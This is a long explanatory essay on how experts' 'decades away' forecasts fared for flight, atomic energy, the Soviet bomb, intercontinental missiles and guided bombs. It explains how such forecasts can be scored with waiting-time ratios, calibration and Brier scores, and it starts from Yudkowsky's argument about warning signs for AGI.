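# "Decades away": how experts' long forecasts for military and computing technology turned out

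## What does "decades away" claim, and how can it be scored?

A long forecast is a statement that a capability will not arrive for about twenty years or more. Scientists, engineers and officials have made such forecasts about aircraft, atomic energy, long-range missiles, guided weapons, chess programs, machine translation and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Some of these arrived within a few years of the forecast, while others took as long as the forecasters expected, or longer. The record matters in practice because a long forecast gives people a reason to put off preparing.

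Much of the current argument goes back to a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. He was arguing against people who wanted a clear sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) was close before they worked on making it safe. Judging from history, he thought no such sign would come. He wrote that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to scientists at the centre of the work. His examples included Wilbur Wright on flight and Enrico Fermi on the nuclear chain reaction.

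Yudkowsky claims that people who say "fifty years" are usually expressing a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do this", which feels the same with fifty years to go as with two. His argument doesn't require experts' forecasts to be too late on average, and he granted that plenty of people called powered flight decades away when it really was. The date of an invention depends on the people who know most, so a scientist with average knowledge of the field has little to go on. People also judge difficulty by today's tools, while the eventual inventors will have better ones. If all this holds, hearing an expert say "decades" should barely change anyone's estimate of the wait. This could in principle be tested by checking whether things that experts placed forty years off took, on the whole, no longer to arrive than things they placed ten years off.

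One reply to the essay compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the one that produces the 1, the expected number of rolls still to go is twenty. That forecast looks absurd when the 1 comes up on the next roll, but it wasn't a mistake. The chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If an invention had the same chance of arriving every year, an expert who honestly said "twenty years, on average" would be implying almost a one-in-four chance of arrival within five, though few listeners would realize it.

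Arthur C. Clarke, the British science-fiction writer, had made a version of the case in 1962, in two chapters titled "Hazards of Prophecy". He sorted bad predictions into two classes. One is the failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see what they imply, according to the extract in Fabius Maximus' blog post *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). One of Clarke's examples is A. W. Bickerton, a professor who dismissed a shot at the Moon in 1926, thirty-three years before a Soviet probe hit it. Bickerton argued that a gram of nitroglycerine holds only a tenth of the energy that a gram of anything needs to escape the Earth. But kerosene burned with liquid oxygen yields more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine does, and the fuel itself does not have to escape. It can burn close to the ground, as long as it passes its energy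 to the payload.

A failure of imagination is more forgivable, because the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but makes no allowance for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. The companion extract, Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), cites the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light, proved him wrong, and within half a century of his death almost all of astronomy was astrophysics.

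A careful reader could have caught Bickerton's mistake in 1926, since the rocket pioneers had already published the right figures. Comte could have avoided his only by making a less confident statement, because no amount of checking would have revealed it. Clarke turned his examples into a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong", but he offered no count to support this claim about frequency.

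### The parts of a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it is definite enough to be right or wrong. A complete forecast names a capability, a standard of performance, a date, a degree of confidence and any conditions. Few do, but *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is unusually complete. It gives a 0.4% probability that by 2043 AI will be able to take over almost all economically valuable work, at a cost of $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. That figure is the product of ten conditional probabilities, for steps that range from inventing new learning algorithms to avoiding war. The standard also requires use at scale, so a capable system that was too expensive to use outside one laboratory would not refute the forecast.

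Richard Woolley is at the other extreme. On becoming Britain's Astronomer Royal in 1956, he called space travel "utter bilge". Clarke enjoyed pointing out that Sputnik flew the next year, but Sputnik carried no traveller, so it may not have refuted him. The first person reached orbit in 1961 and the first landed on the Moon in 1969, and Woolley had not said which of these he was dismissing.

People also treat "impossible", "not for thirty years" and "not soon" as the same claim. One working example refutes "impossible", but no amount of waiting can confirm it. "Not for thirty years" gives a date, but it could be a minimum or a best guess. If the technology takes sixty years, the forecast was right as a minimum but thirty years too early as a best guess. "Not soon" can't be scored until the speaker says what "soon" means. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, made an undated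 forecast that sounds like a statement about physics when he told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years".

Forecasts can also include conditions that are easy to miss. The astronomer Simon Newcomb declared practical long-distance flight out of reach with known substances, machinery and forces, but allowed that a wholly new discovery might change that. The Wright brothers used a petrol engine and wings, which were already known, so his exception did not apply.

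Forecasters most often leave out how confident they are. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that most of the past forecasting exercises it examined gave no degree of confidence. The rest tended to use words such as "possibly" and "likely", which can stand for very different probabilities. Without a number, readers can't judge how well a forecaster did, because being right half the time is a respectable result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a poor one for someone who claimed 90%.

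Yudkowsky once pressed a conference panel of eminent AI researchers for something more definite. They had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, and he asked for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist answered that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50 to 60%. That answer specifies a capability, a standard, a date and at least a rough confidence. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the talk of distant AGI had no real model behind it. A critic replied that someone can have a sound view of the next forty years without having ready answers about the next two, and that "very confident" can mean anything from under 90% to over 99%. The critic has a point about the silence, but the question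 produced a forecast that anyone could check, which the panel discussion had not.

### When has a technology arrived?

A forecast with a date still needs a rule for what counts as arrival. Arrival could mean first demonstration, when the technology works once; fielding, when an army or a company issues it to its users; or wide use, when it becomes common. These can be decades apart. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The networks that became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

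Some pessimists' forecasts were about wide use from the start. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William Pickering accepted that a machine might cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, but thought that only people who could afford a yacht could pay for it. Cheap tickets would therefore have counted against his forecast, but a single ocean crossing would not.

The waiting-time ratio measures a forecast's error by dividing the wait that the forecaster expected by the wait that occurred. A ratio above 1 means that the capability came sooner than forecast, and a ratio below 1 means that it came later. In an invented example, an engineer says in 2000 that a robot able to clear a minefield unaided is thirty years away. A prototype clears a test field in 2006, an army issues the robot to its engineers in 2015, and by 2040 it is standard equipment everywhere. The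 ratio is 30 ÷ 6 = 5 if the wait ends at the first demonstration, 30 ÷ 15 = 2 if it ends at fielding, and 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 if it ends at wide use. The engineer was too pessimistic by the first two measures and too optimistic by the third. Critics and defenders of experts will tend to pick the date that suits their case, but the fair choice is whichever milestone the engineer had in mind, if the original words reveal it.

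An ordinary average of the ratios exaggerates early arrivals. If one capability came four times sooner than forecast (ratio 4) and another took four times longer (ratio 0.25), the ratios average 2.1, although the two errors are equal and opposite. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 1, which is the sensible answer. The ratio also needs a single forecast date. When a forecaster gives probabilities for many years, the natural choice is the median arrival year, by which the capability has an even chance of having arrived. The median can fall well before the average. With the twenty-sided die, the average wait for a 1 is twenty rolls, but the chance of having rolled a 1 passes one half at the fourteenth roll.

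### Scoring probabilities

Calibration is one of two measures that apply to forecasts with probabilities. It is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The statistician Philip Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), defined it over a long run of weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the days given a probability of rain close to some value, the share on which it rained matches that value, and the same holds for other values. Ranges can be tested the same way. If someone gives many ranges of dates, each with 75% confidence, three quarters of them should contain the true date.

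The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster gives three capabilities the following chances of arriving by 2010:

| Capability | Stated probability | Arrived by 2010? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
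| A | 10% | No | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| B | 80% | Yes | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| C | 30% | Yes | 0.7² = 0.49 |

The gaps add up to 0.54, so the score is 0.18. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Rounding the same opinions to certainties ("no", "yes", "no") would have scored 0.33, because the "no" to C adds 1 to the total.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the score to stop forecasters from gaming their own assessments. A forecaster who believes that the chance is *p* but announces *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the announcement, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing what they believe. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who tries to win with unjustified zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". His original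 version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale.

Brier also compared forecasters with a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19, so they showed skill. It took a longer series of 85 forecasts to expose the forecasters' overconfidence. When they gave rain at least an 80% chance, it rained only half the time.

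If an expert gives something a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast is not refuted, since one such event in ten should happen. *Failures in technology forecasting*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, makes this point about Fermi, whose "remote possibility" apparently meant 10%, and argues that judging his calibration would require an unbiased sample of his predictions. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives twenty independent events a 10% chance each still has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one of them happen. Almost any good forecaster with a long enough record will therefore have made a forecast that looks foolish when quoted alone.

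Readers of the post objected that most people take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10%, and that a badly worded forecast harms people who rely on an expert as much as a wrong one does. They are right, and this is a reason to ask experts for numbers, but it does not show that the expert's own estimate was poor.

### The selection problem

People repeat predictions that events have made ridiculous, but nobody collects the cases where engineers said "not for thirty years" and were correct. Yudkowsky and Ord were arguing a point when they cited their famous cases. *Failures in technology forecasting* observes that someone searching for failures would be almost as likely to find four good examples if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. Such cases prove that confident experts can be badly wrong, but they are almost no evidence of how often that happens.

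Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, answered that hand-picked cases are still evidence if the pool is small. If history contains only about a hundred important technologies, and flight and nuclear weapons both took nearly the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies were surprises. The reasoning is sound, and 2% is not negligible for a dangerous technology. But it gives only a minimum rate of surprises, and we can't infer from it how often forecasts fail.

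Selection works in the other direction as well. Muehlhauser found that writers who think long-range forecasting is feasible list predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list ones that failed badly. Clarke thought too much imagination was much rarer than too little, yet in a talk from around 1970 he wrongly predicted that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably happen by the year 2001". Studies that score large batches of forecasts avoid some of this selection but have other problems.

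Even a complete list of forecasts is biased if the forecasts are recent. If experts predicted in 2016 that each of a hundred capabilities was at least thirty years away, and ten of them had arrived by 2026, those ten forecasts would be the only resolved ones (those whose outcome is known), and all ten would be wrong. The other ninety could not be proved right until 2046. A tally of resolved forecasts would therefore show a failure rate of 100%, when the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The distortion is worst for AI, because so many of its long forecasts are recent. The 2043 forecast, for instance, could be proved wrong in any year before its deadline but cannot be proved right until the deadline has passed.

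## Are the most quoted failures genuine? Flight, atomic energy, the Soviet bomb and long-range missiles

Writers who distrust long forecasts keep repeating the same few stories, but some are much better documented than others. Stenographers took down what General Leslie Groves said about the Soviet bomb and what Vannevar Bush said about missiles. Newspapers printed Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" remark about atomic energy within two days, though reporters disagreed about the wording. We know the remarks of Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Admiral William Leahy from people who recalled them years later, and a famous line about computers has no good source.

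### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In November 1908, at a gathering in Paris described by Amos Aviation, Wilbur Wright confessed to the French aviation enthusiasts honouring him that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "man would not fly for fifty years". He said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. The evidence is therefore Wright's recollection, seven years later, of a private remark that he used as a joke in a speech. Later retellings give the forecast as "not within our lifetime" and even "a thousand years".

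Wright really was discouraged in 1901. That summer's glider had produced about a third of the lift the brothers had calculated, and they left their camp at Kitty Hawk unsure whether to go on. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched some of the trials, told them their results were better than anyone else's so far. A few weeks later, on 18 September, Wright lectured to engineers in Chicago. The text, Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, contains no fifty-year forecast. He argued that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had solved balancing and steering, because the other difficulties were minor.

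The brothers built a wind tunnel that autumn, replaced the faulty lift figures and made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903. Taken literally, the remark has a waiting-time ratio of about 21 (50 years forecast, 2.3 years elapsed). I would not put much weight on that number, because the remark seems to have been a discouraged inventor's aside, and Wright was back at work within weeks.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Fermi's ten per cent

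Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. A cable of that date, in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reported that he called the hope of releasing atoms' energy by splitting them "moonshine". *Nature* quoted him that same week as saying "the merest moonshine". In another version he added "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", a qualifier that Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* stresses. With it, the statement was true. But the text in a 1939 biography of Rutherford goes further, saying he believed that we were "not likely ever" to get commercially valuable energy from the atom. So the qualifier doesn't fully excuse his forecast, although he never gave a date.

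Rutherford sounds harsher in a later recollection by the physicist Edward Teller, who was interviewed for Web of Stories late in life. Teller recalled Rutherford spending twenty minutes or more on the "complete fools" who thought nuclear energy could be released. He couldn't say whether he had heard this before or after a related conversation with Leo Szilard.

Rutherford had a technical reason, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Experimenters split nuclei by firing protons at them, and accelerating them all took far more energy than the few successful hits released. He was right about protons, but James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before, and nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no electric charge. In Clarke's terms, overlooking the neutron was a failure of nerve. Nobody could yet have known about fission, the splitting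 of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered only in December 1938.

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. By his own later account, he was waiting at a traffic light when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the timing of this moment is disputed. Szilard did apply for a patent on the idea in 1934, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

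Szilard had not found the element he needed. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. On 21 December 1938, before he had heard the news of fission from Berlin, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. So for five years the physics supported Szilard little more than it supported Rutherford, and Invention & Technology lists Niels Bohr, Robert Millikan, Albert Einstein and Isidor Rabi among those who shared Rutherford's view. Of these cases, this comes closest to an expert consensus that proved wrong. The first controlled chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

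Fermi gave his "ten per cent" estimate in the first weeks of 1939. Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing on fission in case Germany built a bomb, and asked Rabi to raise it with Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". The only account is Szilard's, recorded some twenty years later.

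Fermi had thought of the possibility of a chain reaction independently, had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington, and was setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Yudkowsky's essay describes him as voicing 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which makes his estimate sound like a dismissal.

It is harder to judge whether ten per cent was a good estimate. For a chain reaction, fission had to release neutrons, and enough of them had to survive to split further nuclei. Szilard had a strong argument for the first condition, because the fragments of a uranium nucleus have too many neutrons for their charge and ought to shed some. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn confirmed this in an afternoon, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a $2,000 loan. The second condition remained uncertain for much longer. Fermi and Szilard thought that uranium in water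 would work until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that the water and uranium together would absorb too many neutrons. Szilard then turned to graphite. Ten per cent looks defensible as the chance that both conditions would hold, though low for the first alone.

The two men disagreed more deeply about what caution required. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. This disagreement is also why the exchange is cited in arguments about AI, for instance in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It. Rabi's point holds even if Fermi's number was reasonable.

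### Leahy's bomb and Watson's computers

Admiral Leahy, chief of staff to Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, supposedly told Truman in April 1945, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The quotation comes from Truman's 1955 memoirs. Leahy admitted in his 1950 memoir that he had doubted the project, so the opinion is well supported, even if the wording depends on Truman's memory.

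Leahy knew about the project when he spoke. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), Roosevelt said in September 1944 that the admiral had recently received full information on it. But Leahy's expertise was in chemical explosives, which was little help in judging fission. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, relied on the people building the weapon. In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), he told Truman on 25 April 1945 that it would "in all probability" be complete within four months, and the first test took place that July.

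The line about computers should not count as a forecast. Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five of them, but nobody has found a speech, letter or article from the period that contains it. A likely origin is a shareholders' meeting in 1953, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., said that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine on a sales trip and had come home with eighteen. The five was a sales estimate for one expensive model, and the company told the story to show how well it was doing.

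### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years after Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, suggested it might need twenty. According to the historian Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves gave three different ranges in the autumn of 1945. In September he allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial work if the Soviets made a major effort, with up to ten at a normal peacetime pace. In October he estimated 5 to 20 years for another great power.

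On 29 November Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, "more likely the latter". With a great deal of American, British and Swiss help, it would need five to seven. The chairman asked whether this was a guess. Groves agreed that it was, though he thought he had a better basis for guessing than anyone else. He added that the true figure might be 40 to 50 years. Time's *World War III Preview* reported his estimate as "20 to 60 years", without mentioning secrecy or foreign help.

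Groves was thinking mainly of factories. Other nations could catch up on the basic science in about two years, he said, but the plutonium works at Hanford had needed more than 10,000 subcontractors. At least half had required special know-how, some of which had taken American industry over eighteen months to acquire. His other reason concerned raw materials, which he declined to discuss when a senator asked about them in open session. Gordin explains that an organisation under Groves had gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium.

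Other well-informed people expected a much shorter wait. Bush and the chemist James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project for the government, told Stimson in September 1944 that any nation with good technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. The project's scientific panel wrote in its August 1945 *Letter to Secretary of War Henry Stimson*, signed by Robert Oppenheimer, that it could not promise American dominance "for the next decades". Szilard said six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, two physicists from the project, said five. The chemist Irving Langmuir, who had visited the Soviet Union in 1945, said three.

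| Forecaster and date | Wait forecast (years) | Wait that occurred (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, November 1945, for a secret effort | 20 | 3.75 | 5.3 |
| Groves, November 1945, with foreign help | 7 | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| Szilard, October 1945 | 6 | 3.86 | 1.6 |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | 5 | about 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Langmuir, 1946 | 3 | about 3.5 | 0.9 |
| CIA, July 1948, most probable date | 5 | 1.16 | 4.3 |

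Gordin observes that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Bush and Conant, who knew as much as almost anyone, are an exception. Scientists also disagreed. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. That April Oppenheimer wrote that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later admitted was "a bad guess". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* attributes "never" to Truman, but that word comes from an anecdote about a private conversation with Oppenheimer.

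The intelligence estimates went wrong in a different way, by becoming less accurate as analysts revised them. In October 1946 the analysts at what soon became the CIA expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The first test came on 29 August 1949, only four months before that range began. Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that by December 1947 they doubted there could be a bomb before 1953. From July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated those dates five days before the test.

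The estimate depended on the assumption that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed no rich deposits on Soviet territory, and they believed that Western control of foreign ore and equipment would keep the Soviets from making up the shortage. But a chemical engineer from a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments could have supported the production of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts noted that the calcium suggested two large reactors, but they set the idea aside because they believed the Soviets could not have enough ore to fuel them. Soviet miners were already working poorer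 deposits in the Urals.

A year later, geologists persuaded them that the reserves were larger than they had thought. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* raised the number of bombs the Soviets might build but kept mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for the first one.

The analysts and Groves both used the American programme's timetable to estimate how long Soviet industry would need. Gordin thinks Groves identified the right obstacles, because the shortage of uranium and the ruined economy slowed the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves underestimated how much Stalin could force through by stripping factories from Eastern Europe and neglecting civilian needs. Unlike the Americans, the Soviets also knew from the start that a bomb would work.

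Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had also passed on details of the American design. Groves knew more about the leaks than most, but seems not to have allowed for them. He considered a secret programme without help and an open one with it, but not a secret programme with stolen help, which is what Stalin ran. The CIA's analysts did consider spying, along with the German scientists working for the Soviets, but judged that the lack of good ore cancelled out any benefit.

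Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits the Air Force as the only institution that got the date right. The Air Force may deserve less credit, because Gordin points out that each service's forecast suited its interests. The Air Force, which would deliver America's own bombs, predicted an early Soviet bomb, and the Navy predicted a late one. Gordin also warns that forecasters often didn't make clear whether they were predicting the science, a reactor, a test or a stockpile. People who said in 1945 that the Soviets were five years away were still predicting five years in 1949.

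### The intercontinental missile

Bush, who had been close to right about the Soviet bomb, testified on 3 December 1945 to the same Senate committee as Groves. He said a 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible for many years, by which he meant one fired from one continent to another, carrying an atomic bomb and precise enough to hit a chosen city. He said nobody in the world knew how to build one, and "I think we can leave that out of our thinking."

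The limits of the best rocket of the day supported his engineering argument. Germany's V-2 carried a one-tonne warhead about 200 miles, while the bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed more than four tonnes. Accuracy was an even bigger problem. Hugh Dryden, an aerodynamicist who surveyed guided missiles for the Army Air Forces that month, estimated that the V-2 could strike within ten miles of its target at full range, according to Gainor's *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (2011). If the error grew in proportion to distance, it would be 150 miles at a range of 3,000 miles. Groves had told the senators that damage at Hiroshima was fairly slight beyond three miles. A warhead would also have to survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere, and no one yet knew how to ensure that.

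Not all experts shared Bush's view. In August 1945 a scientific group under Theodore von Kármán, the leading aerodynamicist of his time, had told the Army Air Forces that German results showed "a transoceanic rocket can be produced". Dryden had doubts about guidance but thought the next war would probably open with missiles fired from 1,000 to 6,000 miles away. General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to prepare for such missiles.

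Two of Bush's assumptions stopped being true in the 1950s. Hydrogen bombs could be hundreds of times as powerful as the first atomic bombs, and designers found ways to make them light. Because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, a bomb 200 times as powerful does similar damage about six times as far away. In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann therefore advised relaxing the required accuracy of Atlas, the planned American missile, from 1,500 feet to two or three miles. The Air Force made Atlas a high priority in March of that year.

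The Soviet R-7 first flew its full range in August 1957, nearly twelve years after Bush's testimony, and the American Atlas did so in November 1958. Both countries began fielding their missiles in 1959, about fourteen years after the testimony. Bush's forecast, which gave no date, is consistent with that record, but his advice to stop thinking about such missiles was much worse, because rockets take years to develop.

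The wait also depended on money. The Air Force had paid for a small test rocket, the MX-774, but ended the programme in 1949 after three launches. Some historians blamed officers who preferred crewed bombers, while Gainor puts more weight on the weakness of early atomic bombs and the technical obstacles. Bush's opinion may have counted too, since he went on to chair the board that coordinated military research. Engineers at Project RAND, a new research group working for the Army Air Forces, were more optimistic. In May 1946 they judged a satellite launcher feasible within five years for $150 million, and noted that it would need only slightly more speed than a 6,000-mile missile. Nobody funded it at that level, and the first satellite went up more than eleven years later, on a Soviet R-7.

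## What was expected of precision weapons, and when did they work?

Vannevar Bush doubted that a missile could hit a city 3,000 miles away, and bombers in the 1940s had trouble hitting even a factory four miles below them. The best-known forecasts about precision bombing were promises of accuracy. In 1940 a bombsight maker described a level of accuracy that aircrews did not reach until about 1968, using a different device. Many doubters thought guided weapons would fail in battle or cost too much, but none of those quoted below said that precision was decades away, so this case offers almost no long forecasts to score.

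### How guidance works and what the accuracy figures mean

An unguided bomb's path depends on the aircraft's speed, height and heading at release, and then on the wind. Correll (2008), in *Daylight Precision Bombing*, gives the example of a bomber at 23,000 feet. If the crew had its speed wrong by two miles an hour and its height by 25 feet, the bomb landed 115 feet from where they expected.

A guided weapon corrects its path on the way to its target. With radio command, an operator watches the weapon and steers it with a joystick. With laser guidance, someone keeps a laser pointed at the target, and a sensor in the bomb's nose moves the fins to keep the reflected spot centred. A cruise missile that uses terrain matching measures the height of the ground beneath it and compares the profile with a stored map. A satellite-guided bomb calculates its position from satellite signals and steers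 to coordinates the crew has loaded, so it works at night and through cloud.

The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target that contains half the bombs. If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance that a bomb lands farther than *r* from the target is 0.5 raised to the power (*r*/CEP)².

Suppose that only a hit within 20 feet will bring down a bridge. A guided bomb with a CEP of 20 feet succeeds half the time. An unguided bomb with a CEP of 500 feet succeeds about once in 900 tries, and it takes 625 of them to match the guided bomb's chance of success. The number of unguided bombs needed to match one guided bomb is the square of the ratio of their CEPs, here (500 ÷ 20)², whatever the target's size. This rule assumes that the bombs are equally powerful and miss independently of one another. Gillespie (2002), in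 *Precision Guided Munitions*, reports CEPs of about 500 feet for computer-assisted bombing in the Korean War and 20 feet for a laser-guided bomb in 1968.

### The pickle barrel

The Norden bombsight combined a telescope with a mechanical computer that worked out when to release the bombs. *Bombing as a Manpower Problem*, from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, traces the famous claim about its accuracy to a journalist who wrote in 1939 that it could drop a bomb in a pickle barrel from 18,000 feet. Theodore Barth, president of the company that made the bombsight, said in 1940 that a 15-foot square was not "a very difficult target to hit" from 30,000 feet. The average Army bombardier that year missed by 400 feet in practice bombing from 15,000 feet.

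The officers who planned the air war used the practice scores. In 1941 they estimated that a heavy bomber at 20,000 feet had a 1.2% chance of hitting a 100-foot square, and that it would take about 220 bombers to have a 90% chance of destroying such a target. The 1942 plan, in *AWPD 42 Tab C*, assumed an average error of 1,000 feet.

Even that was too hopeful at first. Correll reports that in 1943 only 16% of the bombs dropped by the Eighth Air Force, the main American bomber force in Britain, fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. By 1945 up to 60% did, with the bombers flying much lower. The average for the war was 31.8%, which implies a CEP of roughly 1,350 feet, or 90 times the width of Barth's square. Barth said the capability he described already existed, so his forecast wait and waiting-time ratio are both zero. The planners did much better because they started from measured miss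 distances.

### The first guided bombs

In September 1940, when a government research group asked the Army for work on guided weapons, the general opinion among American engineers was that an ordinary bomb fell too fast for anyone to steer it. J. P. Molnar, a member of the group, changed his mind after seeing a television camera built for falling bombs. The Army was using a steerable bomb, the Azon, in combat by 1944.

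Germany was the first to make a precision weapon work, sinking the Italian battleship *Roma* with a radio-controlled bomb, the Fritz-X, on 9 September 1943. Gillespie gives the bomb a CEP of 15 feet and a hit rate of 30%. These figures can't both cover every bomb dropped, because a CEP of 15 feet means that half the bombs land within 15 feet of the aim point, and a bomb that close to the middle of a battleship has hit it. The CEP presumably leaves out the bombs that malfunctioned or went astray, which makes the weapon look better than it was.

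Azon could steer only left and right. A falling bomb keeps most of the aircraft's forward speed, so the bombardier saw it almost directly below him and couldn't judge whether it would land short or long. Crews in Europe dropped about 3,000 before giving up on it, and the project's officer admitted that accuracy had fallen alarmingly since the tests in Florida. It did better in Burma, where the targets were long, narrow bridges and the defences were weak. Crews there destroyed 27 bridges with 459 bombs, or 17 bombs per bridge.

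Its successors in Korea were little better. Crews dropped 489 Razons, which could also be steered for distance, but only 331 responded to control, and they destroyed 15 bridges. Crews often kept bombing a broken bridge for practice, so the bombs were more effective than these figures suggest. The six-ton Tarzon destroyed its target in six of 28 combat drops. One apparently exploded when a damaged bomber jettisoned it, killing the crew and the group's commander, and the Air Force abandoned the weapon in 1951.

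Tarzon also shows that a cautious judgement can quickly go out of date. According to the wartime research committee's history, published in 1947, large guided bombs would need "considerable fundamental research", but Bell Aircraft already had a working design.

### Laser guidance and the Thanh Hoa bridge

One early forecast about laser guidance was roughly right. In February 1963, less than three years after the first laser, scientists at the US Army's missile laboratory in Alabama wrote that the parts needed for a weapon to home on a laser spot seemed "feasible in the near future". The Air Force tested laser-guided bombs in combat five years later. But most of the scientists' sixty-page report was about using lasers to injure soldiers and disable vehicles directly, and no one had fielded the weapon it described when Gillespie wrote in 2002.

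Army leaders thought laser guidance impractical and wouldn't pay to develop it. An Air Force colonel, Joseph Davis, took up the idea with Weldon Word, an engineer at Texas Instruments. Word's team proposed to mount the sensor in a swivelling head shaped like a badminton shuttlecock. The airflow would keep the head pointing the way the bomb was travelling, without the gyroscopes that had made earlier designs complicated. When Word presented this to military experts in August 1965, they burst out laughing, he recalled in 2001. The official in charge gave the team $99,000 but hedged by paying a rival firm as well.

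The first test bomb, in July 1966, missed by 148 feet, and the eighth, that December, missed by ten. In combat trials in 1968, the original version had a CEP of 75 feet. A more streamlined version, with steering fins at the front, had a CEP of 20 feet, and a quarter of its bombs hit the target directly. By 1972 a guidance kit cost about $3,000.

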